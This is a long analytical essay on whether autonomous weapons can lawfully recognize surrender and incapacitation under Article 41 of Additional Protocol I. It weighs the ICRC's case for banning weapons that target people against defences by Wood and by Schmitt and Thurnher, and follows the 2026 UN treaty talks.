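# Can autonomous weapons reliably recognize surrender and incapacitation?

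## The legal protection and the weapons in question

The laws of war, or international humanitarian law, forbid attacks on a fighter who has surrendered or is too badly wounded or sick to go on fighting. An autonomous weapon, once a human has activated it, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. A soldier in a trench might hear an autonomous drone approaching, drop their rifle and raise both hands while nobody is watching through the drone's camera. Whether the soldier lives then depends on what the drone's sensors detect and how its designers and commander set it beforehand to respond.

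In wars between states, Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, protects anyone who is *hors de combat*, French for "out of the fight". Most arguments about machines and surrender concern a few words in this short article.

### Article 41, phrase by phrase

The article's opening rule protects anyone who "is recognized or who, in the circumstances, should be recognized" as being out of the fight, and provides that such a person "shall not be made the object of attack". The rule covers attackers who know that a person is out of the fight and those who don't know but ought to. A soldier who shoots a surrendering enemy therefore can't be excused for missing the raised hands if anyone paying proper attention would have seen them. Even *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), a paper that defends autonomous weapons on legal grounds, accepts that the attacker's actual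 belief is irrelevant. The words "in the circumstances" soften the demand, because smoke, darkness and distance limit what anyone could see. Lawyers disagree about whether the poor quality of the weapon's own sensors also counts as a circumstance.

The ban on making a protected person "the object of attack" covers only attacks aimed at that person. If a missile aimed at a tank also kills a wounded soldier lying next to it, that death seems to fall outside the plain words of the article, though other rules may apply.

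Article 41 protects people in three situations. The plainest is when a person is "in the power of an adverse Party", as a prisoner under guard is. Some scholars read the phrase more widely, to include a completely defenceless fighter at the enemy's mercy who has not been physically seized. On that reading, a soldier with an empty rifle and an armed drone overhead might be protected before making any gesture of surrender. Others hold that an able-bodied combatant stays a lawful target until they offer to surrender.

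For the soldier in the trench, the relevant protection is the one for surrender, which covers a fighter who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". The fighter must do something to show this intention, and an attacker has no duty to guess at it. But the article doesn't specify a gesture, and clarity depends partly on who is looking. Buchan therefore asks, in *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law* (2018), whether the opposing force could reasonably discern the offer.

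Article 41 also does not oblige the attacker to invite surrender. Under Article 42, attackers must give someone who has parachuted from an aircraft in distress and landed in enemy-held territory a chance to surrender before attacking them, unless they are plainly engaging in a hostile act. Ordinary soldiers are owed no such chance, and the US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* (2015) treats them as lawful targets even when they are asleep or standing in a mess line, so long as they are not hors de combat.

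Incapacity is the remaining route to protection, and it requires no action from the fighter. It covers a person "rendered unconscious" or "otherwise incapacitated by wounds or sickness" who "therefore is incapable of defending himself". The fighter may give no signal at all, so the attacker is responsible for noticing. Being wounded isn't enough unless it leaves the person unable to defend himself, and *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* stresses that a badly hurt soldier who keeps fighting remains a lawful target. Under the American position, a sleeping soldier is also a lawful target, but to a camera overhead he may look exactly like a man unconscious from blood loss, who is protected.

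Under all three routes, a person keeps the protection only if he "abstains from any hostile act and does not attempt to escape". A soldier who raises both hands and then grabs the rifle again loses it. So a person or machine has to keep checking whether the protection still applies, rather than rely on a single gesture. A wounded soldier crawling away might be trying to escape, or might be looking for a medic.

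If unusual conditions of combat prevent captors from evacuating prisoners, the article's last paragraph requires them to release the prisoners and take all feasible precautions for their safety. A raiding party with no room for prisoners therefore has no right to kill them. The same ought to hold for a force that sends a machine that can't hold prisoners, though the drafters in 1977 were presumably not thinking of such machines.

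Older treaties already gave prisoners of war extensive protection. But as Michael Cottier explains in a commentary on the statute of the International Criminal Court, in a passage that the Case Matrix Network reproduces, a soldier who lays down their arms does not become a prisoner of war until they actually come into the enemy's power. The drafters needed Article 41 because its ban on attacking people hors de combat covers the interval. The soldier in the trench is in that interval, which could last a long time with only a drone on the scene.

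### The rules around it

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military one and that the treaty does not otherwise prohibit attacking it. The second requirement means they must also check for the protections in Article 41. Confirming that a figure in a trench wears an enemy uniform is therefore not enough, because an enemy in uniform may be surrendering. Article 57 also requires attackers to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or has special protection, which presupposes that someone is still able to notice.

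In *Target Selection by AWS*, Sari (2026) argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual person or object selected for engagement. If that is right, a commander who has established that a valley holds only enemy troops has not finished verifying, because the particular soldier an autonomous weapon selects may have just surrendered.

Two other articles often come up in the debate. Article 40 prohibits denial of quarter, which means ordering that there be no survivors, threatening to leave none, or fighting on that basis. Critics ask whether deploying weapons that cannot recognize surrender could amount to denying quarter. Article 37 prohibits perfidy, which includes faking surrender or injury to kill, injure or capture an enemy who believes the act.

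All of this applies to wars between states. For civil wars and other conflicts with armed groups, the basic text is Article 3, which is identical in all four Geneva Conventions of 1949. It requires humane treatment for fighters who have "laid down their arms" and for those out of the fight through "sickness, wounds, detention, or any other cause". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the laws of war, sets out this wording in its *Commentary of 2016, Article 3* (2016). Unlike Article 41, Article 3 does not define hors de combat.

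The United States has never ratified the 1977 treaty, so Article 41 does not bind it as a treaty rule. It is still bound by customary law, the rules that states follow in practice and accept as law, which binds states whatever treaties they have joined. *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law* (Henckaerts, 2005) sets out the rules that a large ICRC study identified. Rule 47 prohibits attacking people who "are recognized as hors de combat", both in wars between states and in internal conflicts. It has the same three routes to protection and proviso as Article 41, and it adds shipwreck to the causes of defencelessness.

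Rule 47 also omits the treaty's words "should be recognized". Read literally, it would never prohibit an attack by a weapon that cannot recognize anyone as hors de combat. That would be a strange result, because the weapons with the worst sensors would have the most freedom to attack. Other customary rules also count against it, since Rule 46 prohibits denial of quarter and Rule 16 requires parties to do everything feasible to verify that targets are military objectives. Still, the difference in wording gives a state outside the treaty a little more room to argue for the literal reading.

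It is hard to determine how much of the rest of the treaty the United States accepts as customary law. *The Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities in Additional Protocol I* (2011) found no single authoritative list of the provisions it accepts. The US government also criticized the ICRC study, although Henckaerts observed in his reply that the criticism mainly concerned the study's method. There is little dispute on the central point, since the American manual also exempts people hors de combat from attack.

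New law specific to autonomous weapons may come, but UN talks in November 2026 left open whether any future measures would be legally binding (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). For now, a weapon has to satisfy these older texts.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Definitions of autonomous weapons used to vary widely. Britain's Ministry of Defence once reserved the term "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", a definition so demanding that Britain could state that it had no fully autonomous weapons. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) contrasts such definitions with a standard view that the US Department of Defense, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch share. The Department defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further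 intervention by an operator". A weapon still counts if a human supervisor could override it but doesn't have to approve each strike.

Lundgren and Wood report that a group of government experts that meets under a UN weapons convention agreed on a similar definition in 2026, though only for systems that can select and engage a target in a way that results in loss of life. The group had already provisionally agreed, in the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), that a weapon does not fall outside the definition merely because a human set the parameters of its targets. Since some human always sets them, any weapon could otherwise be excluded on that ground.

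The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) describes how an autonomous weapon works. After a human activates the weapon, its sensors measure something around it, such as heat, shape, speed, weight, sound or radio emissions. The weapon compares these measurements with a target profile, which is a generalized set of sensor readings such as the outline or infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. If they match, the weapon strikes. The user has not chosen that particular target and probably won't know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where. This process doesn't require artificial intelligence, and even a landmine that goes off under a certain weight fits the description.

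Suppose the profile is "a warm object of human shape and size, in this area, carrying something long". The soldier in the trench matches it while firing. With the rifle on the ground, the soldier may stop matching it, but only by chance. A soldier who surrendered with the rifle slung across the back would still match. For surrender to make a reliable difference, the designers have to include criteria for hands, posture and weapons, either in the profile or in a separate check that can veto the strike.

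A remotely piloted weapon, by contrast, has a human operator, who may sit far from the battlefield. The ICRC's *Frequently Asked Questions* on drones points out that operators identify the targets, control the weapon and decide to fire. An operator can therefore see a person raise their hands, but may not see it clearly. The same document notes that the cheap drones that pilots steer through a front-facing camera often carry low-resolution analogue cameras, which make it hard to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones.

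Some weapons fall between the two. An operator may select a target, then let the drone lock on and fly the last stretch by itself. The ICRC does not count this as an autonomous weapon, because a human selected the target. But if the video link has dropped, a soldier who surrenders in those last seconds is about as badly off as one facing a fully autonomous weapon.

### Objects, people and two kinds of error

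Weapons that find their own targets have existed since at least the Second World War. Fleming (2025), in *Why we should limit the autonomy of AI-enabled weapons*, gives the example of the Mark 24 Fido, an American torpedo that used microphones to home in on German submarines from 1943. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists several systems that have been in service for decades, including the Phalanx gun that defends warships against missiles, the Navy's Aegis combat system, the Army's Patriot air defence batteries, and Harpy-type munitions, which circle over an area and dive on radars.

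According to the ICRC, militaries today typically use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians. Many of these weapons are fixed in place, and a human supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene. Mines are the main exception, and armies have used them far less carefully. An anti-personnel mine, which a person sets off by stepping on it or coming near, is in effect an autonomous weapon against people, and it cannot recognize surrender. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines. The ICRC also sees militaries becoming interested in a wider range of targets and situations, including the use of offensive munitions that loiter while they search for targets.

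An incoming missile can't surrender, and an enemy radar is a military target by its nature, so its legal status probably won't change between the weapon's activation and the strike. Ships and aircraft with crews can surrender. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* mentions that ships can signal it by lowering their flags and aircraft by waggling their wings, but a torpedo guided by engine noise will detect neither signal. Changes in status are hardest to detect when the target is a person on foot. A person's status can change "within seconds", in the ICRC's phrase, through something like an arm movement or a loss of consciousness, which may barely alter their outline or heat signature.

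The ICRC contrasts a soldier who is laying down a weapon and raising both hands with one who is about to shoulder a weapon and attack. The two movements could look similar in sensor data. If an autonomous weapon mistakes the surrendering soldier for an attacker, the error is a missed surrender, and the soldier is injured or, more often, killed. If it mistakes the attacker for someone surrendering, the error is a false surrender reading, and the attacker survives to shoot at the troops of the side that sent the weapon. If that side has no troops nearby, it may lose only a drone and an opportunity to strike, unlike a side that sent infantry. The same two errors arise with the wounded, when a weapon strikes someone unconscious or spares someone who is only lying in wait.

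A typical recognition system scores how much a figure looks like a person surrendering, and the weapon holds its fire when the score is above a threshold. If designers lower the threshold, the weapon spares more people who are surrendering, but also more who aren't. Article 41 doesn't specify how to balance the risk of attacking the first group against the risk of sparing the second. Article 50 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but Article 41 has no matching rule for doubt about whether a soldier is out of the fight.

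The ICRC and many other critics hold that recognizing surrender requires a human judgement of context that no target profile can capture, and that autonomous weapons should therefore never target people. Defenders answer that the law requires only the recognition of clear signs, which some machines can do, and that commanders can keep a weapon away from situations it can't handle. Others focus on how long the weapon acts alone after a human last looked, since a soldier who was firing then may have both hands in the air when the weapon arrives.

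## The case that machines cannot judge surrender and should not target people

Since 2021 the ICRC has asked states for a treaty banning autonomous weapons from targeting people. It set out the legal argument at length in a paper first published in October 2025. The argument starts with who has to obey the law and only later turns to what machines can perceive.

### The assessment at activation

The laws of war bind people rather than machines. The ICRC accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks in the process, but it holds that a human must determine whether an attack is lawful and answer for that determination. A soldier with a rifle makes that determination while looking at the target. With an autonomous weapon, nobody has to intervene after activation, so the ICRC places the assessment at activation and treats each strike as an attack that began then. It acknowledges that lawyers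 disagree about when an attack begins. To support its view, it cites a 1996 agreement on landmines, which applies several of the rules on attacks when soldiers lay a mine rather than when someone steps on it.

Because the commander can't know at activation what the weapon will strike, the ICRC holds that they must make sure beforehand that every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active, allowing for any reasonably foreseeable change. Surrender is foreseeable in an infantry battle, so a commander who sends a drone over a line of trenches for half an hour has to allow for the possibility that a soldier who is firing in the second minute will have both hands up in the twentieth.

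No one can check an unlimited number of possible strikes, so the ICRC concludes that armies may use autonomous weapons only against types of target whose legal classification will probably stay the same between activation and strike. An enemy radar qualifies, but a civilian bus that an army has borrowed to move troops does not, because it may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon finds it. People are even less suitable targets, since a fighter can become protected within seconds.

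A weapon might in principle detect that a person has surrendered or become incapacitated, but the ICRC doubts that it could do so reliably. Target profiles are general by design, and the signs that a person is protected are too varied to list in full. States even disagree about whether a white flag means surrender or only a wish to talk. A wounded soldier may lie still, gesture incoherently from pain, or move towards the enemy line to surrender and get treatment, and a sensor could easily register that movement as an advance. The ICRC therefore finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. It adds that using weapons that cannot recognize surrender or incapacity could amount to denial of quarter, especially if they operate in swarms.

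The ICRC's argument depends on the premise about the profile more than its place at the end suggests. If a weapon could reliably detect that a soldier had surrendered, the commander could count on it to hold its fire and wouldn't need the soldier's status to stay the same. So the ICRC has to show that machines can't track such changes, and it supports this with examples of ambiguous movements rather than tests of recognition systems.

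The ICRC would still allow autonomous attacks on tanks and warships because they are military targets by their nature, and so are unlikely to turn out to be civilian objects. But a tank remains a military target even after its crew has stopped it and climbed out onto the turret with their hands up. If the argument against targeting people is that their status can change, it also applies to the crew. To be consistent, its proponents would have to limit these attacks to uncrewed objects or accept some risk of killing people who have surrendered.

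### Why a ban and not better sensors

In an advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) calls on states to prohibit the autonomous weapons it considers unacceptable and regulate the rest. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes treaty language for the prohibition that concerns people. The clause covers weapons designed or used to be "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and weapons whose target profile otherwise represents people. It would prohibit the drone over the trench regardless of how good its camera was.

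Better sensors would not meet the ICRC's objection that a fixed profile is too rigid to recognize surrender. A sharper thermal image shows more precisely how far an arm is raised, but someone still has to decide beforehand which arm movements count as surrender. Engineers could instead build a system that keeps learning as it operates, but that would probably fall under another ban the ICRC proposes, on weapons whose effects users cannot understand, predict and explain. A compromise would be to train a system on many examples of surrender, freeze it, and measure how often it errs before anyone deploys it. The ICRC would still want the user to be able to explain the system's behaviour, which is a stricter demand than knowing its error rate.

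The ICRC is also wary of technical fixes because of the history of landmines. States first restricted mines in 1980. In 1996 they added requirements such as fencing, monitoring and limits on how long certain mines stay active. The next year most states gave up on that approach for anti-personnel mines and banned them outright, though anti-vehicle mines remained lawful. The ICRC's proposed clause borrows the mine ban's phrase about presence, proximity or contact. But the comparison is limited, because a mine can't distinguish a soldier from a child and states banned mines largely because they harmed civilians. The history of mines is therefore little evidence of whether a camera could learn to recognize raised hands.

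The ICRC also has reasons unrelated to recognition. It worries that police forces might adopt weapons that armies developed for use against people, and that armed groups might acquire or modify them. It also objects on ethical grounds to letting a machine's process trigger a person's death. And it thinks a ban works best before armies come to depend on a weapon, as when states banned blinding lasers in 1995 before anyone had fielded them.

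The ICRC is asking for new law to deal with a serious risk of violations, so it doesn't need to prove that every autonomous attack on a person would already be illegal. It points out that states have often banned weapons that the general rules did not forbid in every case, because the humanitarian risks outweighed the military value.

### A duty to consider the individual

Human Rights Watch has campaigned against fully autonomous weapons since 2012 and wants them banned. It argues that they could not meet the standards of the laws of war and would remove safeguards outside the law, such as a soldier's compassion. Compassion matters for surrender because a soldier may spare someone the law would allow them to kill, such as an exhausted enemy who hasn't yet raised his hands. Most of the organization's public case concerns civilians, though. Its *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons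 Threat* (2026) warned shortly before the November talks that a failure to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed.

In *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, the legal scholars Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016) were dissatisfied with the usual debate about autonomous weapons. Some people argued about whether the weapons would produce good results, but someone can always answer a prediction of bad results by imagining better technology. Others held that the weapons were wrong whatever the results, but anyone who takes that position has to accept more deaths just to keep machines out of the decision.

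Their alternative comes from administrative law, which governs how officials use their powers. An official with discretion over people's cases must actually consider each case. A licensing officer who rejects every application of a certain type without reading it has "fettered" that discretion, meaning restricted it in advance. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, a presentation to the experts at the UN talks, Lieblich (2016) gave two reasons for the rule. Considering the case shows respect for the person affected, and officials make better decisions over time if they can adjust to unforeseen circumstances.

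Lieblich argued that modern war increasingly resembles this kind of official power, since advanced armies often fight armed groups in places where no functioning government protects the inhabitants. The attacker then decides the fate of individuals and owes them some of the consideration that officials owe the people they govern. On this reading, the treaty's duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians requires the attacker to keep exercising judgement up to the last moment before firing. Nobody does so with an autonomous weapon, because its makers and users have settled its response in advance, and the person in front of it never gets individual consideration.

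Lieblich also answered several objections. One is that the programmers exercised discretion when they wrote the software, but they did so before the case arose, which the rule forbids. Another is that the commander exercises it at launch, but Lieblich thought a commander probably could not predict what a sophisticated weapon would do, and that a weapon simple enough to predict would be too crude to comply with the law. A designer might program the machine to freeze whenever a situation becomes too complex, but recognizing that complexity already takes discretion.

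Bullets and shells raise a harder problem, since nobody can reverse the decision to fire them after firing either. Lieblich replied that the time between decision and impact is negligible, so circumstances are very unlikely to change in a relevant way. That reply works for a rifle but less well for a cruise missile that flies for an hour. It also makes the objection depend on elapsed time, which a commander could reduce by activating the autonomous weapon later.

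For the soldier in the trench, the most important step in the argument is its extension from civilians to combatants. The traditional law allows attacks on soldiers because of their status, and if only status mattered, nothing about the individual would need to be considered. Lieblich argued that the rule protecting people hors de combat requires someone to decide whether a particular soldier is out of the fight, so some "kernel of discretion" must remain even on a battlefield without civilians. He also noted that some scholars want to require armies to capture enemies where they can, which would call for still more individual judgement.

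This is the least secure part of the theory, and Lieblich cautiously said only that the duty "might apply" to enemy troops. It is hard to describe an army as governing the soldiers who are shelling it. The description fits better when a soldier has dropped his rifle and an armed drone is overhead, because the attacker then has nearly complete power over someone who poses little threat. But a person or machine must recognize the surrender before the attacker can know that the relationship has changed.

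### What a perfect detector would change

These arguments mix claims about present machines with claims about any machine. The ICRC's statement that a target profile is "unlikely" to cover all the relevant signals is a prediction that engineers could prove wrong. But its claims that only humans can reliably assess context, and that no formula can capture the legal assessment, seem to rule out future machines as well. That stronger claim doesn't follow from the signals being open-ended. Human soldiers often understand gestures that nobody taught them. A system trained on examples might do the same, and testing could show whether it does.

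Lieblich limited his objection to machines that lack human-like metacognition, the ability to reflect on one's own thinking. His description of weapons running on "pre-programmed algorithms" also fits the software of 2016 better than current AI models, which can respond sensibly to situations that no programmer listed. It is unclear whether such responses count as the discretion he had in mind, and he gave no test for deciding.

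Suppose engineers built a detector that was always right, at the instant of the strike, about whether a person was out of the fight. The premise about inadequate profiles would then be false for surrender and incapacity. Soldiers would still change status within seconds, but the weapon would detect the change. The worry about denying quarter would largely disappear. The ICRC would still require a human assessment, but a commander could now meet that requirement on this point, because they could truthfully conclude at activation that no strike would target someone hors de combat. The ICRC could resist only by insisting that a human must judge each soldier individually, which is closer to Lieblich's position than to the argument from stable status.

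Even a machine that never missed a surrender could misjudge whether a civilian is a lawful target. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The thief is a lawful target during the theft if they intend to help the enemy, but not if they intend to sell the weapons. Reliable surrender detection would therefore not remove the case for banning weapons that target people.

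If a detector could recognize surrender without anything like reflection, Lieblich's argument from respect would still hold in full, and so would Human Rights Watch's point about compassion, but the argument from better decisions would lose most of its force about surrender. *Programmed to Obey* (2025) makes a case similar to the one about compassion, even against autonomous weapons that follow the rules better than humans do. The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but don't oblige anyone to carry them out, and the article's case rests on the value of the human capacity to show more restraint than the law demands. A soldier who finds an enemy asleep may decide to leave him alone, while a machine that applied the legal categories perfectly would strike. Anyone persuaded by this should oppose the weapon even if it recognizes surrender flawlessly. But this argument concerns mercy towards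 people who aren't legally protected, and it gives no reason to expect mistakes about those who are.

### The 2026 treaty talks

Governments have discussed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people mainly under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention works by consensus, so a few states can block a decision. Its expert group agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons in 2026, but as of August that year the group's draft report contained no ban on targeting people. The ICRC complained about this omission and about the loss of a safeguard in the December 2025 draft that would have limited these weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature. It still urged states to adopt the text as a basis for negotiating a treaty.

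The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, shows that governments disagreed about the result. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, called the agreed elements "a monumental result". His summary listed a definition, requirements for human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on accountability, but no ban on targeting people. Austria complained that important paragraphs had disappeared and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. It wanted the Review Conference in November to open treaty negotiations. Russia saw no convincing case for new prohibitions or restrictions and said states should choose their own forms of human control. Britain and China welcomed the report and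 spoke of a new mandate for further work, but did not demand a treaty.

The Review Conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law covers the weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The conference instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate.

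Support for a treaty has grown quickly. Reaching Critical Will reported in *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) that 42 states declared themselves ready in September 2025 to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) put the number at over 70 by August 2026. During the November conference, it counted 98 states in a broader category, those that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey, writing in Asia Times, were also encouraged by a November 2025 vote in the UN General Assembly, where 156 states backed a resolution drawing attention to the challenges these weapons raise.

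None of these figures measures support for a ban on targeting people, because a government can want binding rules on human control, or vote for a resolution expressing concern, without accepting the ICRC's clause. It is unclear how many of the 98 would accept it. Russia rejects new prohibitions of any kind, and the United States prefers voluntary norms to binding ones. Under the consensus rule, either country could keep the clause out of whatever the expert group drafts by the end of 2028.

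## The case that some autonomous weapons can meet the duty

With no ban in force, a commander who sends an autonomous drone over a trench has to obey Article 41 and related rules. Defenders of these weapons think commanders can comply when using some of them in some places. Nathan Wood, a philosopher at the Hamburg University of Technology, argues for this view in detail in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (*Texas National Security Review*, December 2025).

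### A duty on people, not on weapons

Wood starts from the premise that the laws of war impose duties on people, not equipment. An artillery shell isn't illegal just because it can't tell a soldier from a civilian. The people who fire it have to choose where and when to do so. In Wood's view, an autonomous weapon likewise only carries out a process that somebody started, so the legal question is whether that person's decision to use it was lawful. A weapon that recognizes little isn't illegal in itself, but a commander may use it in fewer places. In an earlier article, *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons*, Wood argues that there is no one simple measure of a weapon's reliability, because it depends on the setting and the user.

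The ICRC agrees that the law binds people, but wants the commander to be sure that every possible strike would be lawful. Wood requires only that the weapon be predictable enough for the mission, and accepts that it will sometimes hit the wrong target.

This argument dates from Human Rights Watch's first call for a ban in November 2012. Michael Schmitt, who chaired the international law department at the US Naval War College, wrote a reply and then expanded it with a colleague, the army officer Jeffrey Thurnher. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, accused the critics of confusing whether a weapon is illegal in itself with whether someone has used it illegally. Their example was the Scud missile, which Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War. It was too inaccurate to fire lawfully at a city, but an army could lawfully fire it at troops in open desert. They also insisted that the law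 can't hold autonomous weapons to a higher standard than weapons that humans operate. Pilots already shoot at aircraft too distant to see, and the law requires people to be reasonable, not perfect.

Schmitt and Thurnher wrote mainly about civilians, and the desert example doesn't apply well to surrender. It is much harder for a commander to find a group of enemy soldiers none of whom might surrender than a stretch of desert with no civilians. Defenders of weapons that target people therefore need a separate argument about surrender, and Wood offers one.

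### What "clearly expresses" leaves for a machine to do

Wood argues, against a common objection, that machines don't need to understand human intentions, because Article 41 leaves it to the fighter to clearly express an intention to surrender. On this reading, the attacker only has to notice that expression, with or without a machine.

Wood adds that the recognized gestures of surrender usually disarm the person who makes them. A soldier who has dropped their rifle and raised both hands cannot shoot. A machine can therefore look for something physical, such as empty hands or a rifle on the ground. Wood thinks machines can already recognize such patterns reliably, and cites reports about South Korean sentry guns.

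The legal scholars Lena Trabucco and Kevin Jon Heller had already taken a similar position in *Beyond the Ban*. They argued that recognizing surrender requires only recognizing actions such as throwing up one's hands or raising a white flag, not sensitivity to context. They were arguing against a paper that Wood had co-written.

*Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status* (Umbrello and Wood, 2021) defended a version of the wide reading of "in the power of an adverse Party". Umbrello and Wood imagined a column of tanks meeting enemy infantry in the desert. The infantry have rifles but apparently no radio, so they cannot hurt the tanks or call on anyone who could. They argued that these soldiers are hors de combat, although they are healthy and armed and have not offered to surrender. If friendly foot soldiers were walking beside the tanks, the same infantry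 would be lawful targets, because they could shoot the foot soldiers. On this theory, an autonomous weapon would have to judge the balance of power in each encounter, and a heavily armoured robot would meet protected people far more often than a flimsy drone would.

By 2025 Wood had rejected the wide reading, arguing that an unarmed person can still kill and that anyone who is neither captured nor incapacitated can choose to keep fighting. His newer argument depends on this change of mind, because if the wide reading were right, a machine that recognized every surrender would still attack people whom the law protects.

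Trabucco and Heller also pointed out that critics tend to assume human soldiers reliably obey the law. They wanted researchers to list the mental tasks that a legal rule requires, measure how well soldiers and machines perform each one, and identify the situations in which each does better. They gave reasons to expect human mistakes, such as stress and lack of sleep, but acknowledged that nobody had made a systematic comparison. Until someone does, we can't conclude from human mistakes that a machine would recognize surrender any better. Their fallback was to let machines attack only categories of targets that are unquestionably lawful. That works for a missile launcher but not for a soldier on foot, who might surrender.

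### The Rendulic rule

Wood makes a different argument about fighters who are unconscious or badly wounded. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear screams and look at each enemy before firing, but the pilot of a fast jet making repeated passes over the same trench can hardly tell whether the first pass left anyone wounded. Wood holds that the infantryman must therefore spare some people whom the pilot may lawfully attack. The legal duty of an autonomous weapon's user would similarly depend on how close the weapon gets and what its sensors can detect.

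This rests on a principle that American military lawyers call the Rendulic rule, under which courts should judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them when they decided. It is named after Lothar Rendulic, who commanded a German army in the far north of Europe in 1944. That September, Finland left the war and demanded that German troops leave within fourteen days. Rendulic's army withdrew into Norway with Soviet forces behind it. He expected them to follow, so he had the population of Finnmark province removed, and his troops destroyed its houses, bridges, ports and communications. The Soviet forces did not pursue him as far as he had expected.

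An American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried Rendulic and other generals in the Hostages Trial. The law at the time prohibited destroying enemy property unless the necessities of war urgently required it. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949), the judges accepted that the devastation might well look unnecessary in hindsight, but held that they had to judge the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time". They acquitted Rendulic on the charge of destroying property because, although he may have been mistaken, he could honestly have concluded that the destruction was necessary.

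The facts behind the acquittal now look doubtful. The Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (2023) summarizes work by historians and lawyers who re-examined the case. The historians concluded that Rendulic thought some destruction necessary, but probably not the devastation of the whole region. Germany's civilian ruler in Norway seems to have proposed that, for political reasons, and Hitler then ordered it. The prosecutors did not press the point, and the judges accepted Rendulic's account without question.

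The rule still stands despite the problems with the case, but it is now stricter. To be excused, a mistake must be both honest and one that a reasonable commander could have made. A commander who makes a mistake because he didn't check the available information has not acted reasonably.

Military necessity poses a difficulty for Wood's use of the rule. He suggests that a commander might lawfully use a weapon with very limited recognition if failure could bring disaster, and gives the example of the Allied fight for the bridge over the Rhine at Remagen. He calls this balancing military necessity against proportionality. But in Additional Protocol I, proportionality limits incidental harm to civilians, and it doesn't permit attacking a surrendering soldier to capture a bridge. The law applied to Rendulic contained an explicit exception for necessity, which Article 41 lacks. The judges who acquitted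 him also said that, without such an exception, commanders must obey the rules even if they lose the war as a result. Urgency may still affect how much checking is feasible before an attack, and Wood's example is easier to defend if he means only that.

### Choosing a weapon that cannot see surrender

Suppose a commander has two drones. One checks for raised hands and dropped weapons before it strikes, and the other strikes any warm human shape. The commander sends the second, and it kills a soldier who has surrendered. Nothing in the drone's data distinguished this soldier from one who was still fighting. If "should be recognized" refers to what that drone could detect, the commander seems to have done nothing wrong, but if it refers to what a reasonable attacker would have arranged to detect, the commander may have broken the law by choosing that drone.

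Defenders have several arguments for the first reading. Armies have long used artillery and aircraft against troops who might have surrendered to infantry, and the law does not oblige them to send infantry instead. Article 41 protects those who should be recognized "in the circumstances", which naturally include the attacker's distance and equipment. Article 57 does regulate the choice of weapons, but it requires attackers to choose means that will avoid or minimize incidental harm to civilians. The treaty has no matching clause requiring them to choose the weapon that gives enemy soldiers the best chance to surrender, though the drafters could have written one if they had wanted that.

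The critics' best reply uses the Rendulic rule itself, which judges a commander on the information available at the time. Rendulic was wrong about what the Soviet army would do, but the commander who sends the second drone knows at launch that it will strike people with their hands up. A court applying the rule has to count this knowledge, along with any reason to expect surrenders in that trench. The rule therefore protects a commander whose drone fails unexpectedly, but gives little help to one who knew what the drone would do.

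According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission, the tribunal also held that a general governing occupied territory had to demand fuller reports if the ones he received were inadequate. A general who didn't was "in no position to plead his own dereliction as a defence". The judges were dealing with the mass killing of civilians under occupation, and an army in battle can't demand information in the same way. But it would be strange if a commander had to ask for a missing report yet could freely choose a weapon that couldn't report a surrender.

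Even Schmitt and Thurnher, early defenders of autonomous weapons, read the verification duty as requiring full use of any sensors that would make identification more reliable, including sensors outside the weapon, wherever militarily feasible. An attacker might have to send an observation drone ahead, for example, unless the risk of losing it outweighed the benefit or other operations needed it more. They also thought it plainly unlawful to leave a weapon's sensors off when they could tell civilian from military aircraft and civilian aircraft might be present. Leaving out a software check for surrender looks similar if the camera already records what the check would need, but less so if the check doesn't exist yet or works so badly that enemy soldiers could easily exploit it.

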